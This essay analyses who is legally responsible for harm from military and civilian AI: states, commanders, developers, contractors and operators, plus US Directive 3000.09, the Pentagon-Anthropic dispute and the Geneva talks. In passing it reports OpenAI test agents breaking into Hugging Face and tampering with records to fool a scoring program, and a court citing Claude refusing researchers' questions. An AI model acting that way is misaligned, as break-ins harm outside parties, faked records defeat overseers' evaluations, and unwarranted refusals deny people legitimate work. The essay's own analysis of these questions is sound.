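In 2001, the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out the rules for attributing conduct to a state, and courts treat most of them as binding custom. A state is responsible for what its own organs do, even when they exceed their orders. It is also responsible for what private people do on its instructions or under its direction or control.

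Most of the argument has been about what counts as "control". In 1986 the International Court of Justice (ICJ), which hears disputes between states, found that the United States had armed, trained and paid the Contra rebels in Nicaragua. But the court did not hold it responsible for the rebels' abuses, because nobody had shown that it had "effective control" of the particular operations. The war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia later used a looser test, "overall control", which the ICJ declined to adopt for state responsibility in 2007. A government that pays a hacking gang but lets it choose its own victims may therefore not be held responsible for the gang's attacks.

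In the supermarket refrigerator case, France doesn't have to prove that Iran controlled the attackers, because it blames a unit of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, which are part of the Iranian state. France would still have to show that the sabotage broke an international obligation. It holds that a cyberattack with effects on its territory can violate its sovereignty, while Britain doubts that sovereignty is a separate rule that a cyberattack can break.

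If the French evidence is right, Iran is probably legally responsible, but there may be no court that can rule on it. The ICJ can hear a case only if both states consent, and France withdrew its general consent in 1974. National courts usually cannot try a foreign state either. In 2017 an American appeals court dismissed a suit by a man in Maryland who said that Ethiopia had infected his computer with spyware, because part of the wrong had happened abroad. That leaves sanctions and "countermeasures", which are non-violent steps that would otherwise be unlawful but that a state may take to make another comply.

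### A state whose missiles hit the wrong place

A state is responsible for everything its armed forces do, so nobody needs to establish who controls a Tomahawk missile. The question is whether those forces took enough care. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the protection of war victims, requires those who plan or decide on an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is not civilian. "Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, including military ones.

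The United States and Iran have signed the protocol without ratifying it. But the United States accepts that customary law, which binds states whether or not they join a treaty, requires it to take feasible precautions. Showing that a state broke this duty doesn't require proof that anyone meant to kill civilians.

New tools can also make the duty stricter in practice. When comparing satellite images took an analyst an hour, an army could reasonably say it had no time to do so for every target. That excuse is weaker once software can compare the images in seconds. A deadline an army sets for itself is also a worse excuse than a missile already in flight, which was the Patriot crews' problem.

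On the public evidence, there is a strong case that the United States broke the duty at Minab. The satellite images and business listings were available, and a US analyst had recorded changes to the site. But Iran has almost nowhere to bring that case. The United States withdrew its general consent to the ICJ's jurisdiction in 1985, and in 2018 it announced its withdrawal from a friendship treaty that Iran had used to sue it there.

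The closest precedent is the downing of an Iranian airliner in 1988. The crew of the American cruiser USS Vincennes mistook it for a fighter and shot it down, killing 290 people. Iran sued the United States at the International Court of Justice, and the two governments settled in 1996. The United States paid $61.8 million for the victims' families without admitting liability.

### The commander

A state can break the law of war through carelessness, but an individual usually must have a guilty mind to commit a war crime. The Rome Statute, which governs the International Criminal Court (ICC), makes it a crime to intentionally direct attacks against civilians or a school that is not a military objective. An officer who honestly believes a school is a barracks lacks that intent, even if the belief was careless.

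The Yugoslav tribunal was less strict and accepted recklessness as enough for a conviction, meaning that the attacker knew of the risk to civilians and went ahead anyway. ICC judges have generally read their statute as requiring more. The UN mission's finding that the United States acted recklessly at Minab might therefore support a conviction under the tribunal's approach but not at the ICC.

There is also command responsibility, which makes commanders criminally liable for their subordinates' crimes. Under the Rome Statute, prosecutors must prove that:

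- the commander had effective control of the people who committed the crimes
- the commander knew about the crimes, or should have known
- the commander did not take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or punish them.

The doctrine of command responsibility fits AI errors badly because it requires an underlying crime, and software cannot commit one. If the analyst who approved a wrong target had no criminal intent either, there is no crime that the commander failed to prevent.

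A commander may still be liable for their own decisions. According to the anonymous Israeli officers, somebody approved Lavender for wide use after learning that about 10% of its identifications were wrong. The duty to verify targets falls on whoever plans or decides on an attack, so it applies at least as much to the person who authorised 20-second checks as to the analyst who carried them out.

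The commander would not necessarily be punished. No treaty says what error rate is acceptable, and the commander could argue that every strike targeted someone the army believed was a militant. Prosecutors would have to show that the checks were so poor that the army was in effect attacking without distinguishing fighters from civilians. A 10% error rate alone probably wouldn't prove that, but a 10% error rate combined with 20-second checks and a policy of bombing family homes might.

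A court also needs jurisdiction. The ICC can try crimes committed on a member's territory or by a member's nationals. Palestine joined in 2015, so the court has claimed jurisdiction over Gaza. Israel, which is not a member, disputes this. In November 2024 the court issued arrest warrants for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, and former defence minister, Yoav Gallant. The announced charges were mainly about starvation and did not concern targeting software.

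Neither Iran nor the United States belongs to the ICC. Iran could accept the court's jurisdiction over crimes on its territory, but that would also expose its own officials to investigation. The UN Security Council could refer the case, but the United States could veto the referral.

American military courts can punish officers for offenses less serious than war crimes, such as negligent dereliction of duty. In practice the military prefers milder measures. In October 2015 an American aircraft attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people after its crew misidentified the building. The military disciplined 16 people, some with reprimands, but charged nobody, reasoning that an unintentional strike was not a war crime. The officials who decide whether to bring charges also belong to the institution at fault, which is one reason the unreleased Minab report matters.

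### The developer: negligence and computer crime

In a negligence suit, the person who suffered harm must prove that the company owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and thereby caused damage for which courts award money. The American judge Learned Hand expressed reasonable care as a formula in 1947. A company is careless if it skips a precaution whose burden *B* is smaller than the probability of the harm *P* times the size of the loss *L*:

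*B* < *P* × *L*

Suppose that pausing some tests for a week would have cost an AI company $2 million, and that continuing them carried a 5% chance of a break-in causing $100 million in damage. Continuing was careless because the expected loss of $5 million was greater than the cost of pausing. Courts rarely have such numbers, but warnings increase the probability that a reasonable company would assign to the harm. OpenAI's alarms in May and June 2026 would therefore be important evidence in a suit over the break-in at Hugging Face.

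No outside criminal was involved in the harm from OpenAI's tests either. That gives a claimant an advantage over a case like Monterrey, where Anthropic could argue that the attacker's crime was the real cause. A California law in force since January 2026 also bars companies from arguing in their defense that their AI caused the harm autonomously, though they can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable.

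Hugging Face might have more trouble with the last element. American courts often refuse negligence claims for purely financial losses when nobody was hurt and no property was damaged. Hugging Face's known losses are mostly stolen data and cleanup costs. The same rule would not protect a company whose agent flooded a town, because the flood would damage property.

A person who did what OpenAI's agents did would have committed a crime. But the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act requires intentional access, an AI agent cannot be a defendant, and a company's intent normally has to come from its employees. No employee is known to have intended the break-in. Victims can sue for money under the act, but they too must prove that the access was intentional.

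Prosecutors could argue that the company deliberately avoided finding out. For many crimes, American courts treat people as knowing a fact if they believed it was highly probable and took steps to avoid confirming it. The decision in June to let a suspicious test continue looks more like misjudgement than deliberate avoidance. Any company that now runs a similar test with a similar flaw will have a much weaker defence, because it can hardly say that it did not expect a break-in.

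### The developer: defective products and reporting duties

Under product liability law, an injured person has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but doesn't have to prove carelessness. American courts have long disagreed about whether software counts as a product.

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026, explicitly covers software, including AI. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court can presume that the product was defective or that the defect caused the harm. A manufacturer owes the same compensation even if a third party, such as a hacker, exploited the defect.

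The directive does not cover much of the harm that attacks in this field cause. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, and damage to property or data that they do not use exclusively for work. The French supermarkets could not have used it to recover the value of their spoiled food, even if the refrigerators' software was defective. A customer injured in one of the fires could have sued under it if the software had been new enough.

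California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act impose duties on the developers of the most powerful models before anyone is hurt. Under SB 53, large developers must publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. They must also report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The New York law, which takes effect in January 2027, requires reports within 72 hours. Both laws let the state fine companies, but neither lets victims sue for compensation.

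SB 53 might not have required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face break-in. The law covers a loss of control that causes death or bodily injury, and nobody was injured. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, if this shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's agents tampered with records to fool a scoring program, and lawyers could dispute whether that qualifies. This uncertainty may be one reason California sued under broader laws on nuisance and unfair competition.

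The EU's AI Act is the most detailed law of this kind, but it does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether an army or a private company runs them. It would therefore not cover a European version of Lavender. The EU excluded these systems because national security is the responsibility of its member states. The act does cover the civilian uses of a general-purpose model sold to both hospitals and armies.

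### The contractor

Companies that supply the American military have a defence that other manufacturers lack. The Supreme Court set it out in 1988 in *Boyle v. United Technologies*, a case about a Marine pilot who drowned because he could not open the escape hatch of his helicopter. The supplier is not liable for a defective design if:

- the government approved reasonably precise specifications
- the equipment conformed to them
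- the supplier warned the government about any dangers that it knew of and the government did not.

Suppliers have further protection when their weapons are used in combat. Families of people killed on the Iranian airliner sued the American government and the makers of the Vincennes' air-defence system. An appeals court dismissed the case in 1992, reasoning that Congress had not meant to allow suits over combat and that this protected the manufacturers as well. Courts have disagreed about how far this protection extends, and it is weaker for a contractor that ignored the military's instructions.

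If families from Minab sued Palantir, the maker of Maven, they would therefore probably lose before a court examined the software. If a court did examine it, the duty to warn would be Palantir's weak point. Some staff at Central Command wrongly expected Maven to flag outdated intelligence. If Palantir's employees at the headquarters knew this and said nothing, the company may not meet the third condition. If none of them knew, Palantir can fairly say that it delivered what the Pentagon ordered.

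### The operator of the damaged system

Someone who falls ill because hackers altered the water supply could sue the utility for negligently leaving its controllers open to the internet with default passwords. The hackers' crime would not necessarily excuse the utility, because such attacks are now easy to foresee. But many American utilities belong to cities, which have some immunity from lawsuits, and a small utility may have little money to pay damages.

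Since 2018, federal law has required water systems serving more than 3,300 people to assess their risks, including cyber risks, but not to meet any particular security standard. The Environmental Protection Agency tried to add cybersecurity to routine inspections in 2023 but withdrew the rule that October, after three states and the water industry challenged it in court. Braham, the Minnesota city whose well malfunctioned in July 2026, has fewer than 2,000 people, so even the duty to assess risks didn't apply. No one there lost water, so there is also little to sue for.

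Europe is stricter. The EU's NIS2 directive makes managers in important sectors approve and oversee security measures, and allows fines of at least €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover for the most essential organisations.

### Whether machines create a responsibility gap

These obstacles concern evidence, courts and money. Some philosophers see a deeper problem in cases where nobody deserves the blame, even when everyone knows the facts.

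In 2004, Andreas Matthias argued that we normally hold people responsible for a machine because they know how it behaves and can control it. But a learning machine changes its own rules as it gains experience, so neither its developer nor its operator can predict or control everything it does. Blaming them for what they could not control would be unfair, so Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines or accept a responsibility gap.

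In 2007 Robert Sparrow applied the argument to weapons. He started from the premise that a war can be fought justly only if someone is responsible for the deaths in it. The developer of an autonomous weapon may have warned that it would sometimes attack the wrong targets. The commander ordered its use but did not choose the victims. Punishing the machine makes no sense, because it cannot suffer. Sparrow argued that using the weapon is wrong if none of the three can fairly be blamed. He compared such weapons to child soldiers, who act on their own but cannot be fully responsible for what they do.

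One argument is that people can be responsible for taking a risk even if they cannot foresee the exact result. We blame a man who lets a vicious dog loose in a park, even though he doesn't know whom it will bite. Sparrow accepts that an army could treat an autonomous weapon like artillery that sometimes misses, with the commander taking responsibility for the risk. He thinks holding the commander responsible becomes less fair as the weapon makes more of the decisions. That seems doubtful, because the commander still chose to use the weapon and could have refused if nobody knew how it would behave.

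Marcus Schulzke (2013) argues that responsibility is shared, because developers and senior officials set the limits within which a machine acts. His account describes military organisations well, but it also explains how blame can be divided among so many people that each person's share is too small to matter.

Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller (2016) accept that nobody may be to blame for some deaths, but deny that this makes it wrong to use the weapon. Engineers build bridges to a high but imperfect standard of safety. If a bridge that met a reasonable standard collapses, there may be nobody to blame, and we don't stop building bridges. On this view, people are responsible for setting a decent standard and for meeting it. The argument works less well for war than for bridges, because civilians in the target area share the risk but have no say in the standard.

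None of the deadly cases described so far is a good example of Matthias's gap, because in each one there were people with enough knowledge or control to bear some of the blame. Engineers wrote the Patriot's rules by hand. At Minab the record was wrong, and several people could have corrected it. OpenAI's agents come closest, because nobody had told them to organise an attack, but staff had seen warnings and could have stopped the tests. Usually, though, there was no court that could try the people involved, or no record of what they knew.

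### US Directive 3000.09

Because it is hard to hold anyone accountable afterwards, the limits that governments and companies set in advance matter more. The main American rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and last revised in January 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). The directive sorts weapons by what the human operator does.

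| Category | The operator's role | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous ("in the loop") | Selects the target or group of targets | A Patriot battery in semi-automatic mode |
| Supervised ("on the loop") | Watches and can stop the weapon | A Patriot battery in automatic mode |
| Fully autonomous ("out of the loop") | Need not do anything after switching it on | Israel's Harpy drone, which finds and attacks radars |

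The directive does not ban any of these, but it requires designs that let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A person must decide that using the weapon in a given situation is lawful and careful, but does not have to approve each shot. Testers must check that the weapon works against a realistic enemy, and test it again if machine learning changes how it operates.

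Three senior officials must approve the weapons covered by this process before development, and three must approve them again before the military uses them. The deputy secretary of defense can waive this review when there is an urgent military need, though Congress must now be told. The 2023 text also exempts some supervised weapons that defend bases and ships against sudden attack, so the review requirement might not have applied to the Patriot batteries that shot down friendly aircraft.

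The directive also excludes cyber weapons and systems that are not weapons, and these exclusions are more important. An AI agent built to attack power grids, as Dubber and Lazar fear, would need no approval under the directive. The second exclusion presumably covers planning software such as Maven, so the program that helped put a school on a strike list apparently doesn't go through the special review required for autonomous weapons.

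The rules may soon change because President Trump ordered the Pentagon on 5 June 2026 to update the directive within 90 days, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The deadline passed in early September, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued a new version. The law firm Crowell & Moring thought the update could bring a major change in policy, in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026).

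The memorandum states that commanders remain accountable, but the obligations it lists in that passage concern free speech, ideological bias, surveillance and privacy. It does not address who is accountable for a wrong strike in cases like Minab.

The Pentagon approved a revision of its targeting doctrine in April 2026 without publishing it, and Bloomberg obtained a copy. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that the doctrine describes a future shift from systems in which a person starts each action to ones "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The document also acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. The official was describing current practice, so the reply can be consistent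 with the doctrine's description of future systems.

The Pentagon does not always follow its own AI guidelines. In October the Government Accountability Office published a survey of officials working on ten military AI projects. Four said their project's requirements did not match the department's principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system once in use, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The office that teaches staff about the principles had filled only three of its ten posts. Ten projects out of more than 300 are too few to generalise from, and some were at an early stage.

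### The Pentagon and Anthropic

A company can also set limits by contract. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. After Claude's reported use in the capture of Nicolás Maduro in January 2026, Anthropic asked how the military was using its model. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) reports that officials began to worry that the company might object to some uses.

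The Pentagon wanted permission to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic was willing to relax its terms but refused two uses, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that such weapons might be critical to national defence but that current AI was "simply not reliable enough" to power them. The Pentagon is not publicly known to have put Claude, or any similar model, inside an autonomous weapon.

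On 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept, and it refused. On 27 February, the day before the strike on Minab, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. On 3 March Hegseth formally declared the company a supply-chain risk (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026)). The label lets the Pentagon keep a company's products out of its own and its contractors' systems.

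Anthropic went to court and got two opposite results because Hegseth had used two different laws. In August, Judge Rita Lin in California found one designation "illegal and baseless" and unlawful retaliation (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). The law behind that designation concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage a system. Lin left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude if it disliked the terms (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*).

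On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The law behind that designation covers the risk that "any person" will sabotage or otherwise manipulate a product (Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*). The majority did not think the government had to prove bad intent. It relied partly on evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and it found it reasonable to fear a refusal during a military operation. The dissenting judge thought the law did require malice (Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA*, 2026).

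*Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, 2026) warns that, under this reasoning, a cloud company that threatens to cut off service over unpaid bills could also count as a risk. Anthropic has asked all the judges of the appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed this on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*), but Morse thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed similar rulings before (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

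The Pentagon's argument is reasonable in principle, because voters can remove a president but not a chief executive, and soldiers need to know that their software will work. But "all lawful uses" is a weaker limit than it sounds, because no law specifically bans autonomous weapons and the main American safeguard is a directive that the Pentagon can rewrite. Anthropic's objection was also about reliability, which a developer often knows more about than its customer does.

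NSPM-11 has since made such contractual limits harder to keep. It orders agencies to make sure no company can disable or restrict an AI system the military depends on, and to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against this policy. A developer that can neither limit nor switch off its model has less control over what happens, so it is less fair to blame the developer for a wrong strike. More of the responsibility belongs to the government that insisted on these terms.

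### The Geneva decision of November 2026

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. On 21 November 2026, they agreed to start developing an international instrument on these weapons. A group of government experts has two years to write it and recommend whether it should be legally binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026).

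The convention works by consensus, so one country can block everything. The main positions were far apart:

- **Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama** proposed negotiating a binding treaty, and wanted to finish within a year. Around 100 countries supported binding rules on a fairly short timetable.
- **The United States** opposed this approach. It had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, as The Science Diplomat reported that month. It has long argued that autonomous functions can make weapons more accurate and so spare civilians.
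- **Russia** also objected, and the Guardian blamed its objections for the failure to agree on treaty negotiations (Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026)).
- **Israel** was the third major military power to oppose the proposal, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*.
- **China** has said that it supports a ban on "unacceptable" autonomous weapons. In a 2022 paper it defined these so narrowly, for example as weapons that nobody can switch off once they have started, that few armies would want one.

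Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said that a binding treaty was still possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity, noting that 163 states had voted in a UN committee the month before to call for negotiations. Such votes, like resolution 80/23 on nuclear command, are not binding.

The Red Cross describes what happened more accurately, because the experts still work by consensus and the countries that blocked a mandate to negotiate a treaty can also block the treaty itself. Supporters could instead negotiate outside the convention, as others did for the treaties banning landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. The United States, Russia and China joined neither. Those treaties still reduced the use of both weapons for years, but limiting military AI by treaty would be harder without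 its main makers.

Even a strong treaty on weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention might miss much of the danger. People approved the strike at Minab, and the Israeli military maintains that its officers approve every target. To address such cases, a treaty would have to cover the software used to prepare those decisions, or require that the person making them have a minimum amount of time and information.

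### Proposed remedies

Strict liability would make an AI company pay for certain kinds of harm even if it had been careful. Victims would no longer have to prove what went wrong inside the company, which would help in cases like the Hugging Face break-in, where the company holds nearly all the evidence. Critics expect strict liability to discourage useful products. Making the developer pay for everything a criminal does with a general-purpose tool would also be odd, so most proposals limit strict liability to especially dangerous activities or to accidents.

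Strict liability works badly when the damage exceeds what the company can pay. Suppose a test has a one in 1,000 chance of causing $10 billion in damage, and the company is worth $2 billion. The expected damage is $10 million, but the company can lose only $2 billion, so its expected loss is $2 million. A precaution that halves the risk is worth $5 million to society but only $1 million to the company. If the precaution costs $3 million, a company that looks only at its own losses will not take it.

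Compulsory insurance can reduce this problem because the premium should reflect the whole expected loss. Each American nuclear plant, for example, must buy insurance, and after a serious accident all of them would contribute to a shared fund, for a total of more than $16 billion. But insurers know much more about reactors than about AI agents. Since the NotPetya attack, they have also tried to exclude state-backed cyberattacks from coverage, so a law requiring insurance would have to forbid that exclusion or leave the government to pay for the worst cases.

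The law professor Gabriel Weil suggested another solution in 2024. When a small accident shows that a company risked a catastrophe too large for it to pay for, a court could add punitive damages for that risk. The Hugging Face case would be a good test, because the harm was modest but the same behaviour could have done far more harm elsewhere. However, a jury would have to estimate the probability of a catastrophe that didn't happen, and experts' estimates of such probabilities differ by a factor of ten or more.

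Reporting an incident doesn't compensate its victims, but it can prevent the next one. Airlines became much safer partly because crews report near misses as well as crashes. SB 53 is too narrow for this purpose because it requires a loss of control to be reported only if it causes death or bodily injury. If OpenAI had been required to tell an outside body in May 2026 that its agents had reached the internet, someone with no interest in finishing the tests might have asked why they were continuing. For attacks on infrastructure, Congress passed a law in 2022 to make operators report serious ones within 72 hours, but CISA missed the October 2025 deadline for writing the detailed rules.

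These remedies do little about armies, which have immunity in most courts and do not buy insurance. In 2016 the law professor Rebecca Crootof proposed that states should pay for serious violations of the law of war by autonomous weapons, even if no person is proven guilty. She calls these violations "war torts". Her proposal would avoid the problem of intent. States have sometimes made similar payments, as after the Vincennes, but voluntarily. A permanent system would need the agreement of the states most likely to owe money.

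Keeping records of decisions looks more achievable. For each target, the military would record the data the software used, the software's version and recommendation, any warnings, who approved the strike, and how long they took to approve it. This would cost little, since these systems already run on computers. The Pentagon accepts the principle for software development. Since September, its developers have had to keep a record of the AI models they use to write or test code, and they remain accountable for the result (MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*).

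Such a record would show whether a reviewer at Minab saw the old satellite images, or who accepted a 10% error rate for Lavender. It would also protect analysts who did their job properly. But the military could keep the record secret. Congress could require the military to send a copy to an inspector outside the chain of command whenever a strike kills more than a certain number of civilians. Without that requirement, the families of the children killed at Minab would still depend on the Pentagon to publish what it knows.
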